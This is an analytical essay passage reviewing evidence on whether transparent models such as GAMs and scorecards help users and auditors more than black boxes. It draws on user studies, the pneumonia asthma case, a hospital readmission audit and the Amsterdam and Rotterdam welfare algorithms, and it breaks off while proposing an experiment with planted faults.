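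So the null on reliance needs qualifying. The third experiment had asked people to price every apartment before they saw the model, but not to guess its output. Seeing the weights may persuade people more once they have formed a view, or one of these results may be partly luck. The team's hypotheses covered neither comparison, and results that point in opposite directions don't support a general claim well. Still, the weight-of-advice result is hard to dismiss as chance, and it is the project's best evidence that transparency can increase reliance on a model worth relying on.

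### What the apartment experiments could not detect

Everyone with a model saw the same prediction for each ordinary apartment, and no participant could change a weight or choose a different model, so the results could not show any benefit that comes from better predictions. In practice, a credit analyst who reads the loan card might notice that it penalises short credit histories too heavily, refit it, and make every later decision slightly better. A lender might read the card and buy a different one.

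The researchers themselves had used the visible weights to find the model's fault with bathrooms. They say their results do not undermine some reasons for wanting a clear model, including this kind of debugging.

The task also left little room for good judgement, since copying the model was the best policy on ordinary apartments. People with the two-input model had six facts that it ignored. Decision researchers call this situation the "broken leg problem", because a model that predicts how often someone goes to the cinema should be overruled if that person has just broken a leg. The six facts were much less informative than a broken leg. Both models explained 82% of the variation in prices, so adding those facts had barely improved the predictions. Participants didn't know this, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that they might have viewed the two-input model differently if someone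 had told them.

The participants were lay people who did one short session and were paid a flat fee, $2.50 in the first experiment and $1.00 in the fourth, regardless of how accurate their price estimates were. A loan officer may use the same card for years and be held responsible for the results. The display may also have affected how participants used the model. The eight-input model gave total rooms a negative weight to correct for the overlap between bedrooms and bathrooms. This made statistical sense, but people may have taken it for a mistake. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits, and add that without a record of how people reasoned, they cannot tell whether those who corrected the model understood its error.

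None of this makes the result wrong for the people and task it covers. The differences between a laboratory and a bank do not show whether a more realistic test would find more benefit or less.

### When a more realistic test removed a benefit

In 2021, Jesus and colleagues asked three professional fraud analysts to review card transactions from an online merchant, and reported that post hoc explanations of a model's risk score made the analysts' decisions more accurate. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) studied the same merchant and the same three analysts with a design closer to the analysts' daily work.

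In the new experiment 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, as in the cases the analysts normally review, compared with half in the earlier one. Analysts could now escalate a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they can at work, instead of having to accept or reject it. The researchers also added two placebos, one that highlighted inputs at random and one that highlighted irrelevant facts such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

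The most important change was probably the measure of success. Accuracy counts a $10 mistake and a $1,000 mistake alike, so the researchers calculated "percent dollar regret", the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. With their settings, approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300 (counting penalties and the fraud it attracts later), while blocking a genuine one costs $80, because the customer may pay another way and probably will come back. Each condition covered 500 transactions:

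| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time, with a ten-minute penalty per escalation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 76.6% |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 82.2% |
| Score explained by TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 81.9% |
| Score explained by TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 80.9% |
| Score explained by LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 83.2% |
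| Score with random inputs highlighted | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 82.7% |
| Score with irrelevant facts highlighted | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 81.2% |

The risk score made analysts faster and more accurate but did not appreciably reduce lost revenue, because it mainly stopped them from blocking genuine orders, and missed fraud costs more. Explanations did not significantly improve any measure of correctness. Two of the three kinds slowed analysts by about 14 and 16 seconds per case, yet analysts reported more confidence in their decisions when they had explanations.

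The earlier benefit had disappeared, but the researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change was responsible. Their null result is also imprecise. Revenue lost was 2.7 percentage points higher with LIME than with the score alone, nearly a third more, and even that difference was not significant. Because the study couldn't confirm a difference that large, it can't rule out a useful benefit either. There were only three analysts, and they saw the conditions in a fixed order with the placebos last, by which time they may have learned to ignore unhelpful highlights.

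The experiment is still a problem for anyone who expects more realistic studies to show that transparency helps, because making this one more realistic removed a benefit. But the analysts had explanations of a random forest, a black box that combines many decision trees, and never saw a model they could read.

### Borrowing from research on post hoc explanations

Researchers have studied post hoc explanations far more than transparent models, and for decisions about individual cases it is partly reasonable to apply the results to both. The fraud analysts saw six inputs coloured green or red, and the contributions from a loan card could look much the same on a screen. If busy people ignore such a list, or lose time to it, they may do so whether or not it is faithful to the model. Random highlights also did about as well as real explanations, which suggests that greater faithfulness would not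 have helped much in that task.

Rudin argues that post hoc explanations may fail because of errors that a transparent model does not make. A few highlighted inputs also don't let anyone learn the model's whole rule or work out what it would have done with a different input. Null results from studies of post hoc explanations are therefore some evidence about how people rely on an interpretable model in single cases, but very little about whether they can audit the model as a whole.

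*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the most cited summary of this wider literature, is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Results did not differ significantly by whether the AI gave explanations or by type of participant.

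Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that explanations do not affect how well people and AI work together, and suggested that researchers put less effort into them. They treated a result that was not significant as evidence of no effect, but their data support that inference only weakly. The experiments they compared also differed in their tasks, participants and systems, and almost 98% of the variation in the main result came from something other than sampling error. They suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on the type of AI, but say they had too few studies to test this.

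*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis by the same three researchers, used AI agents to extract 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two. This time, people gained more from AI that gave explanations (p = 0.002). Workers recruited through online task sites gained less than other participants (p < 0.001), which gives some support to the worry about relying on Mechanical Turk. Both findings are exploratory and uncorrected for multiple comparisons, and the researchers' checks on the agents were small. The analysis also excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it covers nothing like the loan card. It gives a reason to distrust the 2024 null on explanations, but no evidence that transparent models help.

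Feedback may explain some of the disagreement. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the experiments in the 2024 review and found that, in the few that gave people feedback, people and the AI tended to do better together than either did alone, especially when the AI also gave explanations. There are too few of these studies to settle the question, but the finding fits the pilot in which people seemed to learn the apartment model's weights. The fraud analysts also said continual feedback was an important difference between the experiment and their real work.

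Positive results need the same care as nulls. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies found improvements from explanations only where the AI alone outperformed both the person and the best team. In that situation, an explanation can raise accuracy just by persuading people to defer to the AI more often, and letting the AI decide alone would have raised it further.

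### Which promises the nulls count against

Several null results are stronger evidence than one. If a benefit of a given size is real and each of three independent experiments has an 80% chance of detecting it, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. Repetition also narrows the interval around the estimated effect. Combining the first and third apartment experiments, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a difference in deviation between the short clear model and the long black box that is close to zero, with a 95% interval of roughly $10,000 on either side.

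Repeating an experiment reduces only the errors that vary from one repetition to the next. All three experiments used the same apartments, the same linear models and workers from the same website, so a fourth like them would narrow the interval without showing anything about loan officers. A null result from a different task with different people would add more, even if it were less precise.

Of the six promises, the null results count most clearly against better reliance, at least for lay people on ordinary cases. For them, the results make a large improvement from switching to a short, clear model unlikely. Transparency alone might still improve reliance under some procedures, as the third experiment suggests. The fashion company's results are a reason for caution about experienced staff too, although its two algorithms differed in more than transparency.

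In three of the four experiments, seeing a model's weights made lay people worse at correcting its errors in single cases. This is stronger evidence than a null result against the promise that people will make such corrections. A supporter could still argue that readable models help when the software flags unusual cases, but the existing experiment on this found at best no harm, so they would need one that finds a benefit.

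The null results don't weaken the case that transparent models help with simulation, since people did predict the outputs of short models better. Nor do they count against using transparent models to find faults in a whole model or check that it is lawful. No participant attempted either task, so a null result on apartment prices is about equally likely whether transparent models are excellent for auditors or useless to them. Contesting a decision is a partial exception. No experiment followed an appeal, but many lay people struggled with "what if" questions about models they could see in full, and a refused applicant may have to answer such a question to know what to dispute.

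## Why might transparency matter to auditors even if it does not help the people using the model?

An auditor who reads a transparent model may find a fault that affects thousands of decisions. Repairing it improves all of those decisions, even if the people making them never look inside the model. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some faults belong to the model and not to any one case.
2. Someone who reads the model's terms (the lines of a scorecard, or the curves of a GAM) can see these faults.
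3. Once somebody repairs a fault, every later decision benefits.
4. So transparency can help even if the people using the model's output do not understand it.

The conclusion also assumes that decision-makers rely at least a little on the model's output. If every loan officer ignored the loan card, repairing it would not change their decisions. The assumption seems safe, since people in the apartment experiments priced ordinary apartments much better with a model than without one.

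A lender could give the whole card to its risk analysts and show loan officers only the score, which would avoid the harm that visible weights caused in those experiments.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.) *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the researchers still rejected the networks because a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die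 of pneumonia.

The pattern was real. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to treat at home would have denied asthmatic patients the intensive care that kept their death rate low.

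The team assumed the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew of several ways to fix that, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they were more worried about faults nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression. Its weight on asthma was also wrong, but anyone could see and change it.

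Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GAM with 46 single-input curves and ten pairwise terms to data on 14,199 of these patients. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) adds heart disease to the list and says he believes the old neural network had learned these patterns too. The GAM was also slightly more accurate than the black boxes in the comparison, with an AUC of 0.858 against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.849 for boosted trees.

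This case supports the claims that some faults are in the model itself and that a reader can see them. It gives weaker support for using a transparent model to make the decisions. The project learned about asthma from one model and applied the lesson to another. A hospital today could likewise use a GAM to find problems in its data, correct for them, and then use a black box. The hospital still wouldn't know what else the black box had learned, which is why the project decided against using one. But the rule-based model was readable too, and it gave no hint of the problems with chest pain and heart disease.

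### How to audit an additive model

An auditor can go through a GAM one curve at a time. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, did this for the pneumonia model with a physician, using an editing tool they had built called GAM Changer. Their work on the age curve shows the steps:

1. Plot the curve, along with the number of patients at each value and some measure of uncertainty. The predicted risk of death rose with age into the 90s, but after 100 it dropped to about the level of someone 30 years younger.
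2. Compare the shape with what specialists know. The physicians had no robust evidence that people over 100 are at lower risk, and feared that the drop would deprive them of care.
3. Trace the odd shape to the data. Very few patients were that old, and Caruana and colleagues had noted that the uncertainty was wide enough to be consistent with a flat line. Another possibility was that people who live past 100 have unusually good genes.
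4. Keep, edit or drop the term. Wang and colleagues gave patients over 100 the same risk as slightly younger ones.
5. Measure accuracy again, both overall and for the people affected. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004, or two patients in the sample of 5,000. The edit affected 28 patients, disproportionately women, and the model now wrongly predicted that two survivors among them would die.

Wang and colleagues chose to drop the asthma term from the model rather than delete asthma from the data. To drop a term, the auditor sets its curve to zero after training. This leaves the average score unchanged because each curve averages zero across the training patients. If the auditor instead deletes the asthma column and retrains the model, the curves for related inputs can shift to absorb part of what asthma used to explain. This is probably why Caruana warns that deleting such variables does not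 solve the problem, and recommends keeping them in the data and editing the model afterwards.

Measuring accuracy again after an edit shows how much accuracy the model lost on past data, but not whether the edit was right. The patients in the test data went to the same hospitals as those in the training data, so the asthmatic patients also received intensive care and often survived. A correctly edited model may therefore score worse on the test. Whether an edit is correct depends on the model's purpose. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting its costs would want to keep the asthma term, because asthmatic patients die less often under current treatment.

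So the audit depends on specialists' judgement, and specialists can understand a pattern in a model, largely agree on its cause, and still disagree about whether it is a fault. Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists, four of whom worked in finance, to try the tool on a model of loan repayment. The predicted chance of repayment rose as an applicant's debt payments went from 0% to 3% of income, levelled off, and then fell. Five of the seven said the initial rise made sense, because people with almost no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the scores of people with very low debt anyway, one of them arguing that a model should not penalise people for having no debt. Another left the rise in place, and another wanted to consult finance experts first.

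### Reading 85 terms in four hours

*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit of every term in a model that predicts which patients will return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. The team trained the model, an Explainable Boosting Machine, on 15,589 stays at a German university hospital. Software selected 80 single-input curves and five pairwise terms. Two senior physicians and the model's developer then inspected all 85 in four hours, about three minutes each. They found problems with 33 and removed 18.

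| Problem (a term could have more than one) | Terms with the problem | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| The team could not work out what the term meant | 17 | 10 |
| The term contradicted medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| The term reflected how the hospital had recorded its data | 8 | 6 |
| The term reproduced a disparity in health care | 0 | 0 |

The clearest success involved five curves for a blood-clotting test. The hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019, so curves learned from older records would have been inaccurate for new patients. But the team noticed the change in histograms of the data, so an auditor of a black-box model might also have found it by checking the inputs.

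Hegselmann and colleagues called their results mixed. Most curves had at least a partial problem, and the team struggled to decide which were bad enough to remove. When team members lacked clear evidence about a curve, they tended to make up an explanation, as the fashion company's allocators had done for surprising recommendations. They also tended to trust the algorithm more when a curve was harder to interpret, which is the opposite of what an auditor should do.

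The team reached its decisions through discussion, and the study did not measure how much the clinicians agreed. Hegselmann and colleagues expected agreement to be low if different people applied the same vague rule for excluding terms.

The effect on accuracy depends on which version of the model is the baseline. The table shows AUC and PR-AUC, a measure that gives more weight to finding rare cases. Higher is better for both.

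| Version | Terms | AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All single-input curves | 1,423 | 0.652 | 0.151 |
| The 80 selected curves | 80 | 0.681 | 0.130 |
| With five pairwise terms added (the version inspected) | 85 | 0.646 | 0.113 |
| After the inspection | 67 | 0.680 | 0.119 |

The final model beat the version the team inspected on both measures, and Hegselmann and colleagues say that the inspection improved performance. But the 80 curves had already reached an AUC of 0.681 before the software added the five pairwise terms. The improvement therefore probably came from removing those five terms, which an automatic comparison would also have rejected. Removing the other 13 terms left AUC almost unchanged and may have lowered PR-AUC slightly. Most of these differences are no larger than the uncertainty in the estimates, so the safest conclusion is that the team removed terms it distrusted without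 losing much accuracy.

Larger models are also harder to audit. Caruana and colleagues also built a hospital readmission model with 4,456 terms, but they discussed only the six most important terms for each of three patients. Reading every term at three minutes each would take more than 220 hours. Sorting the terms by importance makes the job manageable, but a fault that seriously affects a small group could end up near the bottom of the list.

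### Finding faults in medical practice

Reading a model can also reveal faults in the decisions that produced its data. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) assume that a patient's underlying risk usually changes smoothly as a blood measurement rises. If the risk curve jumps or reverses at a round number, doctors may be starting treatment at that number.

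One example from Lengerich and colleagues is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In records from one hospital's intensive care units, the risk of death was highest for patients with moderately raised creatinine, between 3 and 5 mg/dL, and fell sharply at higher levels, even though those patients had worse kidney function. The use of continuous renal replacement therapy, in which a machine does the kidneys' work, rose sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. They suggest that more patients with lower creatinine levels might benefit from this treatment.

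They also automated part of the search. At each possible threshold, their software replaces the jump in the curve with a straight line and checks how much worse the model then fits the outcomes:

T = log P(Y | X, f) − log P(Y | X, f*)

f is the original curve, f* is the version with the straight line, Y is the patients' outcomes and X is their recorded characteristics. A large positive T means the jump fits the data better than a smooth change. A second test checks for places where risk rises and then falls. It excludes places where risk falls and then rises, because these usually mark a healthy range.

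Tests like these make an audit depend less on what a few auditors happen to notice. The tests can't explain why a jump occurs, and some apparent jumps may be due to sparse data. Lengerich and colleagues say that establishing a causal link between a threshold and patients' outcomes will take prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time. Fixing this sort of fault is also harder than editing a curve, because doctors have to change how they treat patients.

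### How much could an audit be worth?

Suppose a lender makes 100,000 loan decisions a year, and a fault in its model makes 2% of them wrong. Replacing a black box with a transparent model might help in two ways. It might make loan officers 5 percentage points more likely to correct each wrong decision, or it might make an auditor 20 points more likely to find and repair the fault before the lender uses the model. The numbers of wrong decisions avoided per year would be:

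case-by-case correction = 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 100

audit = 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 400 expected

The audit's benefit is four times as large because transparency raises the auditor's chance of finding the fault by 20 points, but raises loan officers' chance of catching a wrong decision by only 5. The audit's advantage doesn't come from one repair reaching every later decision, because the number of decisions and the share affected are the same in both calculations. If transparency raised the auditor's chance by 5 points, the two benefits would be equal, and if it raised it by 2 points, the audit would prevent only 40 wrong decisions. The number of decisions does affect the cost, since the lender pays for one audit but has to pay loan officers to look carefully at every file.

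The 400 is also an average. A single lender has an extra 20% chance of avoiding all 2,000 wrong decisions and an 80% chance that transparency makes no difference. If auditors repair only half of the faults they find, the expected benefit falls to 200. A bad edit affects as many decisions as a good one, so an auditor who changes a correct curve may create thousands of errors.

User studies provide some evidence about the 5, and the true value could be negative. The 20 is invented, and we can't get a real figure from the pneumonia project or the German hospital because no second team searched a comparable black box for the same faults.

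### Could auditors test a black box instead?

An auditor can study a black box by giving it inputs and recording its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least this much access. The method works for any type of model, and its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. An auditor could have found the asthma problem this way, by switching asthma from "no" to "yes" in real patient records and checking whether the predicted risk fell.

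Knowing what to test is harder. In a black box, the effect of asthma may depend on any combination of the other inputs. Even if all 46 inputs in the pneumonia data were yes-or-no questions, there would be 2^46, or about 70 trillion, possible patients. The GAM's 56 plots fully describe how the model scores every one of them. An auditor who reads the plots can therefore find errors that affect patients nobody thought to test, though the auditor may still miss some errors.

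In a small example from the apartment experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented their three-bathroom apartment using the visible weight of $350,000 per bathroom, because no real apartment in their data led both models to the same bad prediction. Testing the models on past sales could not have produced that case. A tester with a black box could also have invented it, but would have had to suspect the bathroom count without seeing its weight.

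*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, though such access could still be a minimum requirement. This doesn't show that auditors need a transparent model, because they could have full access to a random forest and still be unable to read its thousands of trees. The case for transparency is that it helps auditors choose what to test. How much this improves on a good set of standard tests is an empirical question.

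### What a reader can miss

A transparent model shows which inputs matter, but not whom they affect. The loan card's line about short credit histories might mostly penalise recent immigrants, but nobody could tell from the card alone. To find out, the lender would have to compare the points that different groups receive.

Amsterdam built a readable model to pick out welfare applications for investigation, but that was not enough to make it fair, and the city still needed tests to find the bias. The model, Smart Check, used 15 data points, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register, a government list of public-sector algorithms. The methodology published by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports identifies it as an Explainable Boosting Machine. Early tests found ethnic bias and the city corrected the model, but Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that biases persisted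 when the city tried it on real applications. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, which describes the same investigation, says that these included a bias against women and that the city eventually scrapped the system.

Curves can also mislead people about the world. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that different training algorithms can produce equally accurate GAMs with different or even contradictory curves. Caruana and colleagues warn that some of their model's curves would change with the choice of other inputs, like the flu vaccination weight in Lipton's example. GAMs with only a few inputs are easier to audit, but Chang, Tan and colleagues found that they can miss patterns and be unfair to rare groups.

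This objection is strong if the auditor wants to know whether asthma protects people from pneumonia, but weaker if the auditor wants to know how the model will treat people with asthma. The model's curve determines that treatment whether or not it reflects a real cause. But the auditor still needs some view about causes to decide what to do next, because someone who mistakes the curve for a medical discovery will leave a dangerous term in the model.

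### Who has to justify a term?

A transparent model also lets people question specific rules. A refused applicant's lawyer could ask why the loan card adds a point for three other recent applications, and the lender could be expected to say who approved that line and why. If the same effect is spread across thousands of trees, the lender can show that the model is accurate overall, but probably nobody approved that particular effect.

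Some of the data scientists Wang and colleagues interviewed already had to answer such questions. Two said they had to remove counterintuitive patterns because lenders must explain their decisions to applicants. One of them described a legal compliance team that inspected the model's behaviour and decided which inputs to keep. The other wanted to give auditors GAM Changer's record of edits, which includes the time of each edit and any reason the editor gives, but worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want." Wang and colleagues accept that their safeguards cannot rule out malicious edits, so the record is useful only if someone other than the editor checks it.

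Publishing a model also lets outsiders check it. The Pulitzer Center, a journalism organisation, reports that Amsterdam disclosed several versions of Smart Check, and data on how it had evaluated real applicants, in response to a public records request. This let journalists investigate why the pilot had failed. In Rotterdam, which scored welfare recipients for fraud risk between 2017 and 2021, journalists used freedom of information laws to obtain the code, the training data and the model. According to *rotterdam risk score*, they found that the model appeared to discriminate by gender and by language skill, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity.

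In both cities, the journalists had data as well as the model. Outsiders can test a published black box but not a secret scorecard, so publication may matter more than readability to a newsroom with programmers. Readability matters more to people without programmers, such as a welfare recipient who sees "language skill" on a list of scored items and can object to it without running any code. The city can still ignore the objection. Amsterdam ran its pilot even though the council of welfare recipients it consulted had sharply criticised the project.

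## Has anyone measured whether experts find more faults in transparent models?

No one appears to have measured this. A direct test would give some experts a transparent model with known faults, give others a black box with the same faults, and count the faults each group found. The nearest studies either had too few participants to compare the two kinds of model or measured something other than faults found.

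### Eleven data scientists and an altered census

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave eleven data scientists at a large technology company a dataset, a model trained on it, and a tool for inspecting the model. The data came from the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants, chosen at random, had a GAM. The other five had LightGBM, a black box made of many decision trees, with SHAP scores to explain it. The two models were about equally accurate (90.7% and 90.4%).

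The team had first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. It then built an example of each problem into the exercise:

| Problem | How it appeared | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | For 10% of high earners, the team replaced the person's age with the average, 38, so predicted income jumped at that age | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees appeared under three different labels | 1 of 11 |
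| Redundant inputs | Two columns both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | The team sorted weekly working hours into four arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | The team asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Limits of debugging | The team asked for improvements based on only 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average. Most of their successes came from the last two rows, which mainly required good sense about old data and small samples. The other four problems were faults in the data itself, and participants noticed these in 11 of 44 chances.

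The researchers also scored generously, giving credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or any call for more testing. They asked about each affected input by name, a hint that a bank's auditor would not get.

Some participants saw the evidence and explained it away. One GAM user noticed the jump at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The clinicians who reviewed the readmission model had also made up explanations for curves they didn't understand. So the audit argument requires auditors to recognise a fault as well as see it. Participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7, so their confidence didn't indicate whether they would recognise a fault.

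These counts combine the GAM and SHAP users, so they don't show which group noticed more problems. The groups were also too small for a useful comparison. Even if all four people who noticed the age problem had used the GAM, the difference between the groups would not have been statistically significant (p = 0.06, Fisher's exact test).

Every participant had a tool, so the study can't show that either tool helped. The two groups also inspected different models. Kaur and colleagues would have preferred to use one GAM for both, but calculating SHAP scores for it wasn't computationally feasible. Any difference between the groups could therefore have come from the model rather than the tool.

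### Easier to read, but still ready to deploy

The same team then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. Participants could not explore the data. Some saw the normal plots for the GAM or SHAP, and others saw scrambled plots, in which the team had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most.

GAM users answered more questions about the plots correctly than SHAP users, with less mental effort. People who saw scrambled plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, and among them, GAM users were more doubtful than SHAP users. Kaur and colleagues call this an argument in favour of GAMs. It is also the study's best evidence for the audit claim, because an auditor needs to doubt a model that looks like nonsense.

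Despite these doubts, few participants in any group mentioned a suspicion about the data, the model or the tool, and the groups did not differ significantly in how many did. Only 18.3% gave the model a low rating for readiness to deploy and 14.2% were neutral, so about two-thirds thought it was ready. Many trusted their intuition or were reassured by the presence of plots. Only 1.9% could accurately explain the score on the axis of a GAM curve or its SHAP equivalent.

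An audit has to produce objections, so I would give the missing suspicions more weight than the lower confidence ratings.

One encouraging sign for supporters is that survey participants with more machine-learning experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, although the team had not planned this analysis in advance. Three of the paper's authors had helped build the GAM software, which makes the unflattering results about it more credible.

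### Adding a group without the tools

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, made the missing comparison in a pre-registered experiment with 119 practitioners. The control group had a black box and no ready-made explanations, so they had to find or write code to investigate it. Two groups had fixed plots, from either a GAM or SHAP, and two had interactive tools, also based on either the GAM or SHAP. Everyone used the census data and answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which input they would remove and why the model had misclassified someone.

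| Group | People | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 25 | 59.2% | 19.7 minutes |
| GAM plots | 24 | 44.2% | 3.9 minutes |
| SHAP plots | 25 | 42.4% | 4.6 minutes |
| Interactive tool with a GAM | 22 | 40.9% | 3.3 minutes |
| Interactive tool with SHAP | 23 | 41.7% | 4.6 minutes |

The control group did significantly better than every other group and took four to six times as long. The researchers attribute this to "satisficing", or settling for an answer that seems good enough. When a plot made one answer look obvious, people stopped there. The control group read more documentation and wrote more code.

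This result counts against the audit claim because the participants were practitioners, with more than three years' experience on average, and some of the questions were about the model as a whole. But the experiment compared ready-made plots with people's own analysis, not transparent models with black boxes. Control participants could open hints with code for some of the same information, and they opened about twice as many hints as people with fixed plots. The GAM users were also free to work for twenty minutes, and a paid auditor who had to sign a report might well do so.

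The GAM's lead over SHAP was less than two percentage points. The published standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to +12 points, so the experiment can't rule out a modest advantage for either.

It also provides little evidence about whether people find faults. The data contained two errors, the false ages of 38 and the doubled education column, and participants only rated how likely it was that errors of each type were present. Every participant's data had both errors, so someone who always suspects errors would have scored as well as someone who had found them. People who answered more questions correctly did tend to suspect errors more (a correlation of 0.30).

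### When experts blame the explanation

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) compared how 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explored passenger records from the Titanic with SHAP. The experts started with hypotheses about the data, ran their own checks and consulted SHAP selectively. The novices studied the plots closely and built their understanding of the data around them. On a quiz, novices got 81% of the questions right and experts 74%, but with so few people, the gap could easily be due to chance.

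Some of the plots showed signs of bias from unusual records. Several experts blamed SHAP and trusted it less, although the problem was in the data or the model. Only two experts correctly distinguished faults in SHAP from faults in the data or model.

A transparent model might prevent this mistake. A strange curve in a GAM is part of the model's calculation, so an auditor can't dismiss it as an error by a separate explainer. This would be a practical benefit of the faithfulness Rudin argues for. But nobody in the study used a transparent model, and experts may find other reasons to dismiss a strange curve. All the participants were also between 21 and 30, and the experts qualified partly through a test of AI knowledge, so they may not resemble a bank's senior model validators.

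### Can post hoc explanations reveal a fault nobody suspects?

The case for transparent models also depends on how well auditors can find faults in a black box when they are given explanations of it. Most experiments on this have used image classifiers with planted faults.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for models that identify dog breeds.

 

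Participants saw heat maps of the parts of each picture that had influenced the model. One model had learned to rely on the background. Most participants noticed that its heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but they did not firmly reject it, and their median ratings were 2 or 3 on a five-point scale of willingness to recommend it. They rejected a model trained on wrongly labelled pictures, mainly because they could see its predictions were wrong.

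Two years later, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied faults that the user has no reason to suspect. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. The paper's example is an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

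The team added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to images, then trained models on them. To confirm that a model had learned the fault, the team added the same signal to new images and counted how often the model switched to the associated answer. The team called a model faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time.

Heat maps could confirm a visible fault if someone already knew which images to check, but they also raised false alarms. On hand X-rays with a tag, the heat maps of faulty models scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to a map that highlights only the tag (identical maps score 1, and unrelated images score close to 0). Normal models ignored the tag, but their heat maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61.

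The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some had a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives median ratings, where 5 means "definitely":

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
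| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV led people to reject the faulty model, and only when they had a warning. That is fair, but even without a warning, heat maps and concept scores lowered the median rating of the faulty model by a point, while people who saw only predictions were as happy with it as with the normal one.

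*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some post hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a way to compare explanation methods on this ability. But even if an explanation contains the evidence, an auditor can miss it, as the data scientist who accepted the jump at age 38 did.

Images also differ from loan records in that an auditor can list every column in a table and vary each one, but can't list everything that might appear in an X-ray. The image experiments therefore don't show that SHAP fails on loan data, though they do show that a tool can be better at confirming a suspicion than at prompting one. Supporters of GAMs claim that reading the curves does prompt suspicions, as it did with asthma.

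### An experiment with planted faults

Suppose researchers recruit people who check credit models for a living. They take a cleaned set of loan records, plant faults in it, train the models, and randomly assign each auditor to one of three groups:

| Group | What the auditor receives |
|---|---|
| Transparent model | A GAM with all its curves |
| Explained black box | A black box with the best available explanation tools |
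| Behavioural tests alone | The same black box, with no explanation tools |

Auditors in every group can submit any loan application and see the model's output. They get the same training data and the same amount of time, and they can write code. Every group needs the data because some faults show up there first, as the change in the German hospital's blood test did.

The researchers might plant the following faults:

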